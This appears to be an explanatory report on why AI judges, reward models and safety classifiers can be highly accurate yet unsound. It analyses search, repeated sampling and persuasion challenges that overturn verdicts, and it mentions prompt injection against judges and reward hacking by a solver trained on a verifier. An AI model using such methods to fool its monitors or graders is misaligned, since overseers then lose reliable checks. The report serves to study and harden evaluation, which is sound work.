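# Why AI judges' verdicts drift under adversarial pressure, and why high accuracy does not make them sound

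## What are a model judge, a verdict and soundness?

A model judge is an AI model that reads a text and returns a decision or a score, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a reply is safe to send, or which of two essays is better. Developers use model judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, lists their current uses: scoring outputs in benchmarks, classifying content in live products, and replacing human judgment in the training loops of other models. A developer usually approves a judge if its decisions agree often enough with expert labels on a set of examples. That comparison shows how the judge performs on average, but not whether it would make the same decision a second time, after an objection, or when an answer was written to win its approval.

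### Four kinds of judge

The most familiar kind of model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with what to assess and which criteria to use. In their survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write it as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the text or texts being judged, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and R is the result. R can be a score for each text, a ranking, or a choice of the best text. People use these judges to compare models, filter training data and check what autonomous agents do.

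A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of text, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* Its main use is in training another model. That model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production safety classifier system at Anthropic that reads a user's message and then follows the model's reply as the model generates it. If the exchange looks like help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the system refuses.

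A trained verifier is a language model trained specifically to check one kind of work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier then received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for each proof, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, if its output followed the required format.

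These kinds overlap. DeepSeek's verifier later served as the reward model for a second model that writes proofs, and a simplified version of that setup is a useful example. A judge receives a mathematics problem and a worked solution, and accepts or rejects the solution without an answer key. A solver writes the solutions and is rewarded when the judge accepts them. A solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument counts as wrong, so the judge should reject it.

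### From a probability to a verdict

A verdict usually comes from a probability or a score, which a rule converts into "accept" or "reject". Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to "accept" for one solution. If the software samples the verdict, drawing it at random according to the judge's probabilities, about seven runs in ten will accept. If it takes the most probable verdict instead, every run will accept, and the verdicts won't show the 0.3 probability of "reject". Judges that write an analysis before deciding add more randomness, since a different analysis may lead to a different score. Shao and colleagues therefore drew eight analyses of each proof in one of their evaluations and took the majority verdict.

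The other common rule is to accept if the score is at least some threshold τ and reject otherwise. The choice of τ depends on how serious a mistake would be. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a later two-stage version, they let a first classifier that takes little compute flag far more, around 10% of traffic, because a flag there only sends the exchange to a more accurate second classifier. A refusal target like this controls how often the system refuses ordinary users, but it doesn't limit how many harmful exchanges score just below the threshold.

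A judge's probabilities can also shift without crossing the threshold that would change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The more probable answer counts as the verdict. They added cues that shouldn't matter, such as an invented citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer. For four types of cue, the typical model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of the prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Checking only the verdict misses these shifts, but they change the reward if the probability is used as one in training.

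### Accuracy, completeness and soundness

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on inputs from a stated distribution. In symbols, if D is the distribution, J(x) the verdict on input x and t(x) the true label,

accuracy = Pr[J(x) = t(x)], with x drawn from D.

Accuracy depends heavily on D. A judge of worked solutions may have very different accuracy on school exercises and olympiad proofs, so a percentage means little unless you know where the solutions came from. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the judge's reasons are correct. Shao and colleagues found that their verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score while citing errors that didn't exist. When they added a second check on the cited errors, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

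Completeness and soundness come from the theory of interactive proofs. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) imagined two machines, a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and argues that a statement is true. The verifier can only do quick computations, but it may flip coins and ask questions before it accepts or rejects. They required such a system to have two properties, now called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the statement is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover with high probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier has only a tiny probability of accepting, whichever prover it faces. In the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the probability of error in both cases must fall below 1/nᵏ for every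 constant k once the input length n is large enough.

Completeness concerns only the prover that follows the rules, while soundness covers every prover, including ones nobody has thought of. Because of soundness, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works.

One of their examples shows how such a guarantee is possible. For a fixed modulus m, y is a square if y = z² mod m for some z. The prover claims that y is not a square. The verifier picks a random z with no factor in common with m, secretly flips a coin, and sends z² for heads or z²y for tails. The prover must say which side the coin landed on. If y isn't a square, then z² is a square and z²y isn't, and a powerful enough prover can always tell them apart. If y is a square, both messages are random squares and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and n rounds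 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for twenty rounds. Eloquence doesn't help the prover, because the verifier relies on its own coin flips and a fact about numbers instead of weighing an argument.

Carrying the definitions over to a model judge takes little notation. Let c be a claim, let s be everything the prover sends in support of it, and let p(c, s) be the probability that the judge accepts. In the running example, c is the claim that a given argument solves the problem, and s includes the wording, the remarks around the mathematics and any reply to an objection. Then:

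- Completeness at level γ: every true claim c has proper support s with p(c, s) ≥ 1 − γ.
- Soundness at level δ: for every false claim c and every s, p(c, s) ≤ δ.
- Soundness error: the highest value of p(c, s) over all false claims c in the stated scope and all s.

A false acceptance occurs when a judge accepts a false claim or an output that fails the criterion. The soundness error is the probability of a false acceptance in the worst case. Because it is a maximum and accuracy is an average, a judge that is right about 99 solutions in 100 can still have a soundness error of 1.

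Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use the same pair of numbers in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person who reviews a language model's claim. They stress that the soundness bound applies to each false claim "with no averaging over tasks". Soundness alone is never enough, because a judge that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero but is useless. It therefore makes sense to keep δ and γ separate.

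These definitions still apply when the verifier is a language model, but the guarantee doesn't. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) ran prover and verifier dialogues between off-the-shelf models and said that formal soundness and completeness don't transfer, because the verifier model can miss a flaw or object to a correct step. In an interactive proof, running the protocol many times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error, because each run is already more likely to reject a false claim than accept it. Nobody has shown that this is true of a typical model judge. If a judge accepts a particular flawed solution 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent samples will accept it about 90% of the time. A model's soundness therefore has to be measured or engineered, and can't be assumed.

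### Verdict drift and its three sources

Verdict drift, or simply "drift" in this report, is a change in a judge's verdict when the facts that should settle it have not changed. For example, a judge might reject a mathematical solution on Monday and accept the same solution on Tuesday. The term "semantic drift" has no settled meaning for judges. Linguists use it for words whose meanings shift over the years, and researchers on text generation use it for text that strays from its topic or from the facts.

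*Jagged Judges* calls drift "wiggle" and measures it against a baseline, the judge's first valid verdict at temperature zero. At that setting, a model always chooses its most probable next word. A flip is any change from the baseline or, on a five-point scale, a move of at least two points. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdicts flip. If the true label is known, a flip towards it is corrective and a flip away from it is corrupting. The baseline is only one draw, and the study doesn't treat it as the only verdict the judge could have given without pressure.

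Some verdict flips are random. Sampling alone can produce different verdicts on the same solution, and repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. Other flips follow a change in something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, padding or an angry tone. Still others happen because somebody pushes the judge towards a particular verdict. *Jagged Judges* tests this kind of pressure with challenges that range from mild doubt, through a counterargument and an appeal to expert authority, to a made-up report that other reviewers disagree. Some of the trials last ten turns, and in the hardest ones a second language model writes each new challenge in response to the conversation so far.

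A raw flip rate mixes these together, but Lukassen and colleagues have a simple way to separate two of them. Let CR be the share of verdicts that stay the same when the identical prompt is repeated, and RR the share that stay the same when an irrelevant cue is added. The "excess", CR − RR, is the cue's effect beyond chance. A judge that changes 10 verdicts in 100 on repetition and 16 in 100 when a fake citation is added has an excess of 6 points. This correction can reverse a comparison. The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests by the raw figures, but in only three by the excess. *Jagged Judges* makes fewer distinctions. It groups repetition, a random string in the instructions and a swap of two arguments under "mechanical consistency" and uses the result as a floor for the pressure tests, although a judge that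 favours whichever argument comes first is biased, not just noisy.

A change of verdict in response to new evidence isn't drift. Suppose the judge rejects a solution because step 4 relies on an unproved lemma, the solver supplies the proof, and the judge accepts. The solution has changed, and the new verdict is right. If the solver instead replies that three professors were happy with step 4, nothing relevant has changed. A harder case is when the solver says that the judge misread step 4. This adds no new mathematics, but the judge may well have misread it. A reversal here is drift under the definition above, but whether it is an improvement depends on whether step 4 holds. The direction of reversals therefore matters as much as their number.

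A judge should sometimes change its verdict. In one of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning of the better answer so that the verdict *should* change, and counted unchanged verdicts as errors. A consistent judge can also be unsound, if it accepts the same wrong solution every time. Drift reduces soundness when pressure or presentation moves a false claim from "reject" to "accept", and reduces completeness when it moves a correct solution from "accept" to "reject".

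### Who would craft an input?

A crafted input is one that someone or something has written, selected or optimised to obtain a particular verdict. The most obvious author is a person who would gain from that verdict. In one of the studies that Al Masoud and colleagues review, instructions that an attacker planted in a response made the judge choose the response the attacker wanted.

Training can do the same without any attacker. Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer to maximise the verifier's score. This kind of training reinforces whatever scores well, so if the judge regularly misses a certain kind of gap, proofs with that gap earn the same reward as correct ones. This can happen even if the solver has no plan and no representation of the judge.

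Selection can put pressure on a judge without anyone trying to fool it, and is perhaps the easiest case to overlook. For the hardest problems, the same team started from 64 candidate proofs, each with 64 verification analyses. They kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, refined them and repeated the process for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. This process will keep a flawed proof that the judge scores highly as readily as a sound one. In this instance, human experts examined the winning proofs and found that 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, were completely solved. That is good evidence about those problems, but a longer search or a different solver might still find flawed proofs that the judge accepts.

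These cases differ in practice by attack budget, which covers how many times the author can query the judge, how much computation they have, and how much of the judge's inner workings they can see. Cryptographers make a similar distinction with computational soundness, which protects only against provers with limited computing power. A claim that a judge resists crafted inputs therefore needs to state the attack budget, because a judge that withstands a solver with one attempt may still fail against a training run that queries it at every step.

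## How can a judge with high accuracy have poor soundness?

A judge's accuracy puts no limit on its soundness error, and writing the two side by side shows why. Write x for an input (a claim c with its support s), D(x) for the probability that x comes up in the test, and p(x) for the probability that the judge accepts it. Then:

- accuracy = the sum of D(x)·p(x) over true claims, plus the sum of D(x)·(1 − p(x)) over false claims
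- soundness error = the highest p(x) over all false claims

D appears in the first line but not in the second. Suppose one flawed proof makes up 0.1% of the test, and the judge always accepts it but gets everything else right. Its accuracy is 99.9% and its soundness error is 1. If the test never includes that proof, accuracy rises to 100% and the soundness error is still 1.

Accuracy does limit the *average* rate of false acceptance. If a share b of the test claims is false and the judge's accuracy is A, the judge accepts at most (1 − A)/b of the false ones. With 99% accuracy and 10% false claims, it accepts at most one false claim in ten. But this limit doesn't identify which false claims the judge accepts, and it doesn't cover false claims that the test left out.

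### Base rates

Even this limit is weak when false claims are rare. If 10% of the test claims are false, a judge that accepts every claim is 90% accurate.

Real judges can come close to accepting everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 buggy programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge it. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be about 91% accurate, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

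Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback of the judges, rejecting 53.5% of it, but it accepted only 83.8% of the good feedback. Its accuracy was therefore about 82%, so a ranking by accuracy would put it below a judge that accepts everything. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at spotting errors, but ranking them by accuracy would be misleading in the same way.

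Balanced accuracy fixes the base-rate problem by averaging the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for choosing judges, but warns that a judge with a higher score may still accept more false claims. For example, a judge that accepts 99% of true claims and rejects 81% of false ones scores 90%. A judge with rates of 88% and 90% scores 89%, although it accepts only about half as many false claims. Each rate is also still an average, taken over all the true claims or all the false ones.

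### What a search finds

Suppose a solver faces a problem it cannot solve, so all its answers are false. The judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and it accepts 1% of the false answers this solver tends to write. If the solver draws 100 answers independently, the probability that the judge rejects them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that it accepts at least one is about 63%. With 500 answers, the probability that it accepts at least one rises to about 99%.

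On a problem that the solver can sometimes solve, correct answers compete with the false ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this case. Let q be the probability that one answer is correct, g the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of false answers that it accepts. One answer then passes with probability u = gq + f(1 − q). If the system draws N answers independently and submits a random one of those that passed, it submits a correct answer with probability

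(gq/u) · (1 − (1 − u)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches gq/u, the share of accepted answers that are correct. More sampling cannot raise the result above that share.

On a hard problem, the ceiling can be low even when the judge is accurate. If the solver is right 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are 98.9% accurate. But the ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 0.009/0.0189, or 48%, so a long search submits a wrong answer more than half the time. If the solver were right half the time, the same judge would give a ceiling of 99%.

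Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used unit tests as the judge and found that when wrong programs are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computation is free. A judge's errors can greatly reduce the success rate even when the judge looks accurate. When *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) randomly flipped 10% of a perfect grader's verdicts, the success rate from choosing among 32 solutions fell from 77% to 53%.

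*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) argues that the balance between a verifier's two kinds of error matters more than its accuracy, because the verifier decides when the system stops searching for a proof. A false acceptance ends the search with an invalid proof, while a false rejection usually only delays the search, because the proof stays in the pool for refinement. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks.

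The 63% figure holds only if the draws are independent and the judge has the same 1% chance of accepting a false answer on every problem. In practice the chance will vary between problems. If the judge accepts every false answer to one problem in a hundred and none to the others, the average is still 1%, but 100 draws on a typical problem will never get a false answer accepted. Correct answers are also unevenly spread. In Iyengar's data, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a correct answer 96% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time.

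An adaptive search can do better than independent draws because it can learn from each rejection. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives an example in which a hidden test consists of one task, picked at random from N, and candidate number j passes only if the test is task j. With N = 100, each candidate considered alone has a 1% chance of passing. A search that works through the list is certain to pass by the hundredth attempt, while independent draws at the same rate have a 63% chance of passing by then.

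### The most that a given budget can find

A judge that always returns the same verdict on the same input has a soundness error of 0 if no false claim can pass and 1 if any can. For a language model that reads free text, the error is almost certainly 1, whether a novice can fool it in one attempt or it has withstood a million attempts.

A useful quantity between the average and the maximum is δ(B), the highest probability with which any procedure within an attack budget B ends by submitting a false claim that the judge accepts. In the example of the unsolvable problem, δ(B) is at least 1% for a budget of one answer, at least 63% for 100 answers and queries, and at least 99% for 500. It never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the soundness error. The success rate of an actual attack is only a lower bound on δ(B), since a more effective procedure with the same budget may exist.

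### Errors of the coin and errors of the input

So far, we have assumed that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. When the software samples the verdict, a false acceptance can have two causes. If the judge accepts a flawed proof 20% of the time, it usually catches the flaw, and each acceptance is due to chance in the sampling. If it accepts the proof 90% of the time, something about the proof misleads it, and it rejects the proof only by chance.

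Repetition corrects only errors caused by randomness in the judge's verdicts. If we run the judge 11 times independently and take the majority verdict, a false claim that passes a single run 20% of the time will pass about 1.2% of the time, but one that passes a single run 90% of the time will pass about 99.97% of the time. A majority vote pushes any probability below one half towards 0 and any probability above it towards 1.

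Majority voting can improve a judge's accuracy while making its soundness worse. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of accepting each false claim in nine cases out of ten, and a 90% chance in the rest. On average, it accepts 27% of false claims. With a majority vote over 11 independent verdicts, that average falls to 11%, but the soundness error, which is the chance of accepting the false claim most likely to fool the judge, rises from 90% to 99.97%.

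An interactive proof guarantees a minimum chance of rejecting any false claim in each round. A language model provides no such guarantee, especially near the limit of its competence, where Sedoc and colleagues expect it to miss flaws.

On at least one benchmark, most of the Qwen3 judges' mistakes were tied to particular inputs rather than varying randomly between runs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled each judge several times on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 adversarial comparisons between two answers. They measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means that a judge's errors on an item are independent across runs, and 1 means that its runs on an item are either all right or all wrong. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Voting therefore improved accuracy very little for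 the smallest Qwen3 judge, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Whether majority voting helps depends on the task. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that for a third of them, at least six of eight judges accepted the answer. When each call went to a judge picked at random from the eight, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points, because fewer of the wrong answers had convinced most of the panel. These results are for a mixed panel, and one judge sampled nine times could behave differently.

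Some systems require every run to accept, which is stricter than requiring a majority. A false claim that passes 90% of single runs passes 11 in a row only 31% of the time. This also lowers completeness, since a correct proof that passes 95% of single runs passes all 11 only 57% of the time. The stricter rule doesn't stop a false claim that passes every run.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes this rule when each false answer has its own acceptance probability α. The probability that a false answer survives k checks is the average of αᵏ, which can be far larger than the kth power of the average α. This happens because each check removes the easy errors, so later checks face mostly errors the judge tends to miss. In Han's worked example, half of the answers are correct and the judge always accepts them. It accepts a false answer 30% of the time on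 average. If ten checks were independent, about 6 in a million accepted answers would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many. If some share of false answers always passes, adding checks cannot bring the false acceptance rate below that share. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but the correlations Yang and colleagues measured in real judges are well above 0.3.

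### What repetition needs: Lu's two conditions

Lu sets out what a randomised judge must satisfy before its repeated verdicts count as evidence that an answer is correct. Let w be a complete record of what the judge reads, including the task, the answer and any permitted transcript, and let p(w) be the probability that the judge accepts it. In the simplest case, where no opponent gets to challenge the answer, there are two conditions:

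- **Probability gap**: for every permitted record w, p(w) is either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. The judge may be noisy, but it always leans clearly one way. The records with p(w) of at least 2/3 form the accepted set.
- **Task-relative soundness**: every answer in the accepted set is correct for the stated task.

Neither a gap nor soundness implies the other, and one of Lu's examples has a gap without soundness. The task is to fix a function that looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value when the position is out of range. The checker tries four positions, all zero or above, although the specification covers eight, including negative ones. A patch that handles only positions that are too high passes all four tests, but at position −1 it returns an item from the list instead of the default. The checker is deterministic, so every p(w) is 0 or 1 and the gap is as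 wide as possible, yet it accepts this wrong patch every time. It would be sound for the narrower task of passing those four tests, which is why Lu calls soundness task-relative.

A judge that accepts every correct answer with probability 0.9 and every false one with probability 0.5 has soundness without a gap. Only correct answers reach the acceptance threshold of 2/3, so the accepted set contains no errors. But each false answer still passes half the time, and a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't lower that rate.

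Together, the two conditions mean that no false claim passes with probability above 1/3, which is soundness at level δ = 1/3. Repetition can then lower that probability. Lu's amplification theorem replaces a single run with the majority verdict from an odd number N of independent runs on the same record. The probability that the majority differs from the judge's more likely verdict on that record is at most e^(−N/18), so 83 runs are enough to bring it below 1%. The accepted set does not change, because a majority vote raises acceptance probabilities above one half and lowers those below it, so none crosses one half.

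The theorem uses standard probability theory and is useful mainly because it separates reliability from correctness. Repetition makes a judge more likely to return the verdict that was already more probable. If a flawed proof is in the accepted set, then with 83 runs the judge accepts it at least 99% of the time.

The theorem also requires that the record stays fixed and that each run uses fresh, independent randomness. It doesn't cover a system that accepts as soon as any run accepts. If a false claim passes a single run with probability 1/4, a majority vote over three runs accepts it 16% of the time, but the "any run" rule accepts it 58% of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover a solver that keeps drawing new answers until one passes, because the solver is then searching over answers.

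A judge that meets both conditions can still withstand a search if the designer plans for it. If every false candidate passes with probability at most δ, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts, then the probability of a false acceptance among 100 candidates is at most 100δ. By Lu's bound, 167 independent runs per candidate keep this total below 1%. Lu notes that good average judge accuracy does not guarantee the limit δ for each candidate.

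It is hard to show that a language model meets these conditions. A single false acceptance doesn't refute them, because they allow false claims to pass occasionally. Running the judge many times on the same false claim is more informative. If it accepts more than two thirds of the time, soundness has failed, and if it accepts about half the time, the gap has failed. But both conditions cover every permitted record, and nobody can test every text of a given length. Mathematicians can prove both conditions for some randomised tests of narrow problems, such as checking a matrix product, but the conditions remain assumptions for a model that judges free text.

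### Why calibration doesn't bound each false claim

A developer could use the judge's confidence scores to limit mistakes. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 95% of the answers scored 0.95 are correct. With calibrated scores, the developer could accept only high-scoring answers and know roughly how many mistakes to expect.

But calibration describes groups of answers. Suppose 1,000 answers receive a score of 0.95 and 950 of them are correct. The judge is perfectly calibrated on this group, yet a threshold of 0.9 accepts all 50 wrong answers every time, so p(x) is 1 for each of them. A solver that learns to write answers like those 50 can submit nothing else, and then a score of 0.95 no longer means a 95% chance of being correct. Lu objects to both conditions of the contract on the same grounds, that calibrated totals cannot prove a statement about every record. Abstaining when the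 judge is unsure doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves the confident mistakes.

Formal guarantees over a distribution have the same limit. In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method bounds, with high probability, the error rate on the cases the system answers, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled data. Newer methods build up evidence from a judge's scores over several steps, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these also depend on how well the labelled data match the cases in deployment. A guarantee of at most 2% errors over a distribution still allows a false claim that appears once in a million cases and passes every time. Ordinary users may never write that claim, but someone who has found it can submit it repeatedly.

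### Where average accuracy is the right measure

However, many judges are used where nobody is trying to win a verdict. A researcher measuring what share of a model's answers is correct cares about the answers the model actually gave, not the worst possible answer. Average accuracy is the right measure for that purpose, and even a judge with a soundness error of 1 may be adequate.

You can even correct a known average error. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge will on average report a share of gθ + f(1 − θ), with g and f as before. You can estimate g and f from a sample with human labels and then solve for θ. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a reported score of 65% corresponds to a true score of 60%. The correction is impossible for a judge that accepts everything. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that such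 a judge reports 100% whatever θ is. Jain and colleagues used a version of this correction on their student-feedback data. Their worst single judge had misjudged one model's share of valid feedback by 17.6 percentage points. With human labels for five models, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

Averages can also be enough when a system searches, as long as it searches the way the developer measured, so best-of-N sampling is not always an attack on the judge. Iyengar estimated error rates from a small labelled sample of the solver's own answers and used them to decide how many answers to draw and how often to check them. On new problems, the best version of the method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting.

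The correction depends on g and f staying the same when the solver changes, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Iyengar's results suggest that it often fails. When the standard unit tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, served as the judge, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more likely to be wrong when they come from a weaker model. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the ones it does write are more likely to pass.

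Reward models show a similar shift. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who relies on average accuracy therefore needs to measure it again whenever the solver changes, even if nobody is attacking the judge.

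## How much do verdicts change when a judge is challenged?

Language models often abandon a correct answer when someone questions it. In their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged models on their first answers and found that accuracy fell. *Jagged Judges* extends the idea to models used as judges, with stronger challenges and longer conversations.

### Nine judges, fourteen tasks and six challenges

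The nine judges were three GPT-5 models, two Claude 4.6 models, two Gemini models and two versions of Grok 4.1. They judged items from six datasets. In three of these, the judge decides whether a reply to a harmful or adversarial request is safe. In the fourth, it decides whether a statement is toxic, and in the fifth, whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. In the sixth, it assesses replies to political questions, once for hedging and once for refusal. The judges answered each of these seven questions on a binary scale and on a five-point scale, which makes 14 tasks. Each dataset supplied 100 items per scale.

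After the baseline verdict, a challenger argues for the opposite one, whether or not the baseline was right. There are six kinds of challenge:

- **Mild doubt** asks whether the judge is sure.
- **Counterargument** gives a reason for the opposite verdict.
- **Expert authority** attributes the argument to an expert with 15 years of experience.
- **Claimed consensus** says that three independent reviewers all reached the opposite verdict, and gives an argument from each.
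- **Cycling** goes through the first four in random order over ten turns.
- **Adaptive persuader** is a second language model that reads the whole conversation and writes a new challenge each turn, for up to ten turns.

Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok 4.1 Reasoning) wrote the arguments for the scripted challenges in advance and took turns as the adaptive persuader. In the long conversations, GPT-5 read each of the judge's replies and recorded the judge's current verdict. A human annotator checked 100 of these transcripts and mostly agreed with GPT-5.

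The study first measured how often verdicts change without a challenge. In its mechanical tests (repetition, a random string and a swap of two arguments), about 2–9% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Repetition alone changed about 5.5% of binary verdicts and 2.9% of five-point verdicts, averaged over the tasks.

### What the challenges did

Challenges changed far more binary verdicts than repetition did, even after one turn. The table gives the average share of verdicts that differed from the baseline after the first and tenth turns.

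| Challenge | Binary, turn 1 | Binary, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Cycling | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

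Citing an expert raised the flip rate only slightly compared with the same kind of argument from an ordinary user, by about two percentage points on the binary scale and less than half a percentage point on the five-point scale.

Claimed consensus was the strongest challenge on the first turn, ahead of even the adaptive persuader. But it's unclear how much of this effect comes from the consensus, because the judge also read three arguments instead of one. A fair comparison would present the same three arguments without attributing them to reviewers, or state the reviewers' consensus without giving any arguments.

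Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that appeals to consensus are especially effective. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images and pushed them towards a wrong answer. When the pressure accompanied the question, simply asserting the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to social consensus. These models were answering questions rather than judging, so the results aren't directly comparable.

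The adaptive persuader's advantage comes from persistence. It did worse than claimed consensus on both scales on the first turn, but by the tenth it was ahead by 11 points on the binary scale and 5 points on the five-point scale. Variety alone didn't help much, since cycling through four kinds of challenge did worse than repeating the claim of consensus.

The five-point scale looks much more stable at first, partly because only moves of two points or more count as flips. A shift from "completely safe" to "mostly safe" does not count. Small shifts can add up, though, and the gap between the scales narrows as the conversation continues. *Jagged Judges* describes binary verdicts as flipping on the first turn or never, which roughly fits the results for the counterargument and the expert. Under the adaptive persuader, however, the binary flip rate rose from 30.5% to 54.5% after the first turn.

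On the five-point scale, mild doubt changed fewer verdicts on the first turn (0.5%) than rerunning the judge from scratch did (2.9%). This is likely because the challenged judge can see its earlier verdict in the conversation and repeats it.

### What the headline figures count

The study's summary gives higher flip rates than the table, at 25–71% under scripted challenges and 62–91% under the adaptive persuader. These ranges appear to run from the least to the most affected task, averaged across the nine judges. For example, the top of the second range is the 91.2% flip rate for detecting AI-written text on the five-point scale.

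The 62–91% range also pools the three persuaders. Each item went through three separate conversations, one with each persuader, and counts as flipped if at least one persuader changed the verdict. The 54.5% and 44.5% in the table are much lower because they average over the persuaders.

The overturn rate for all three persuaders pooled together is only somewhat higher than the strongest persuader's own, but far higher than a typical persuader's. When judges used the five-point scale to detect AI-written text, the published rates imply that GPT-5.4 alone overturned about 83% of verdicts and Claude 4.6 Opus about 65%, against 91.2% for all three together. On one of the binary safety tasks, GPT-5.4 alone overturned about 67%, Claude about 48%, and all three together 69.7%.

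Both ways of counting are legitimate. The average applies to someone who gets one conversation with the judge, while the pooled figure applies to someone who can start again with a different persuader and keep the best result. The pooled figure is therefore more relevant for a developer who allows unlimited appeals.

The 25–71% range can't be an average over all the scripted challenges either. If 25% is the lowest rate among the 14 tasks, the average on each scale must be at least 25%. On the five-point scale, only claimed consensus reaches 25% by the tenth turn. The range therefore describes either claimed consensus or some count that pools several challenges or turns. The first-turn columns of the table are a better measure of what a single objection does.

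### Does pressure make verdicts worse?

A flip can be an improvement if the first verdict was wrong. *Jagged Judges* checked this on the five of its six datasets that have ground-truth labels. It found that 56–63% of flips under the five scripted challenges, and 70% under the adaptive persuader, were corrupting, meaning that they changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The study concludes that judges' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them, outweighs accurate reassessment.

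The figures show that pressure lowers accuracy. If a binary judge flips a share w of its verdicts, and a share c of those flips is corrupting, its accuracy falls by w(2c − 1). With the persuader's average flip rate of 54.5% and a corrupting share of 70%, accuracy falls by about 22 percentage points. For claimed consensus at the tenth turn, where 60% of flips are corrupting, it falls by about 9 points. These estimates are rough because the corrupting shares combine both scales and the flip rates include the political tasks, which have no labels.

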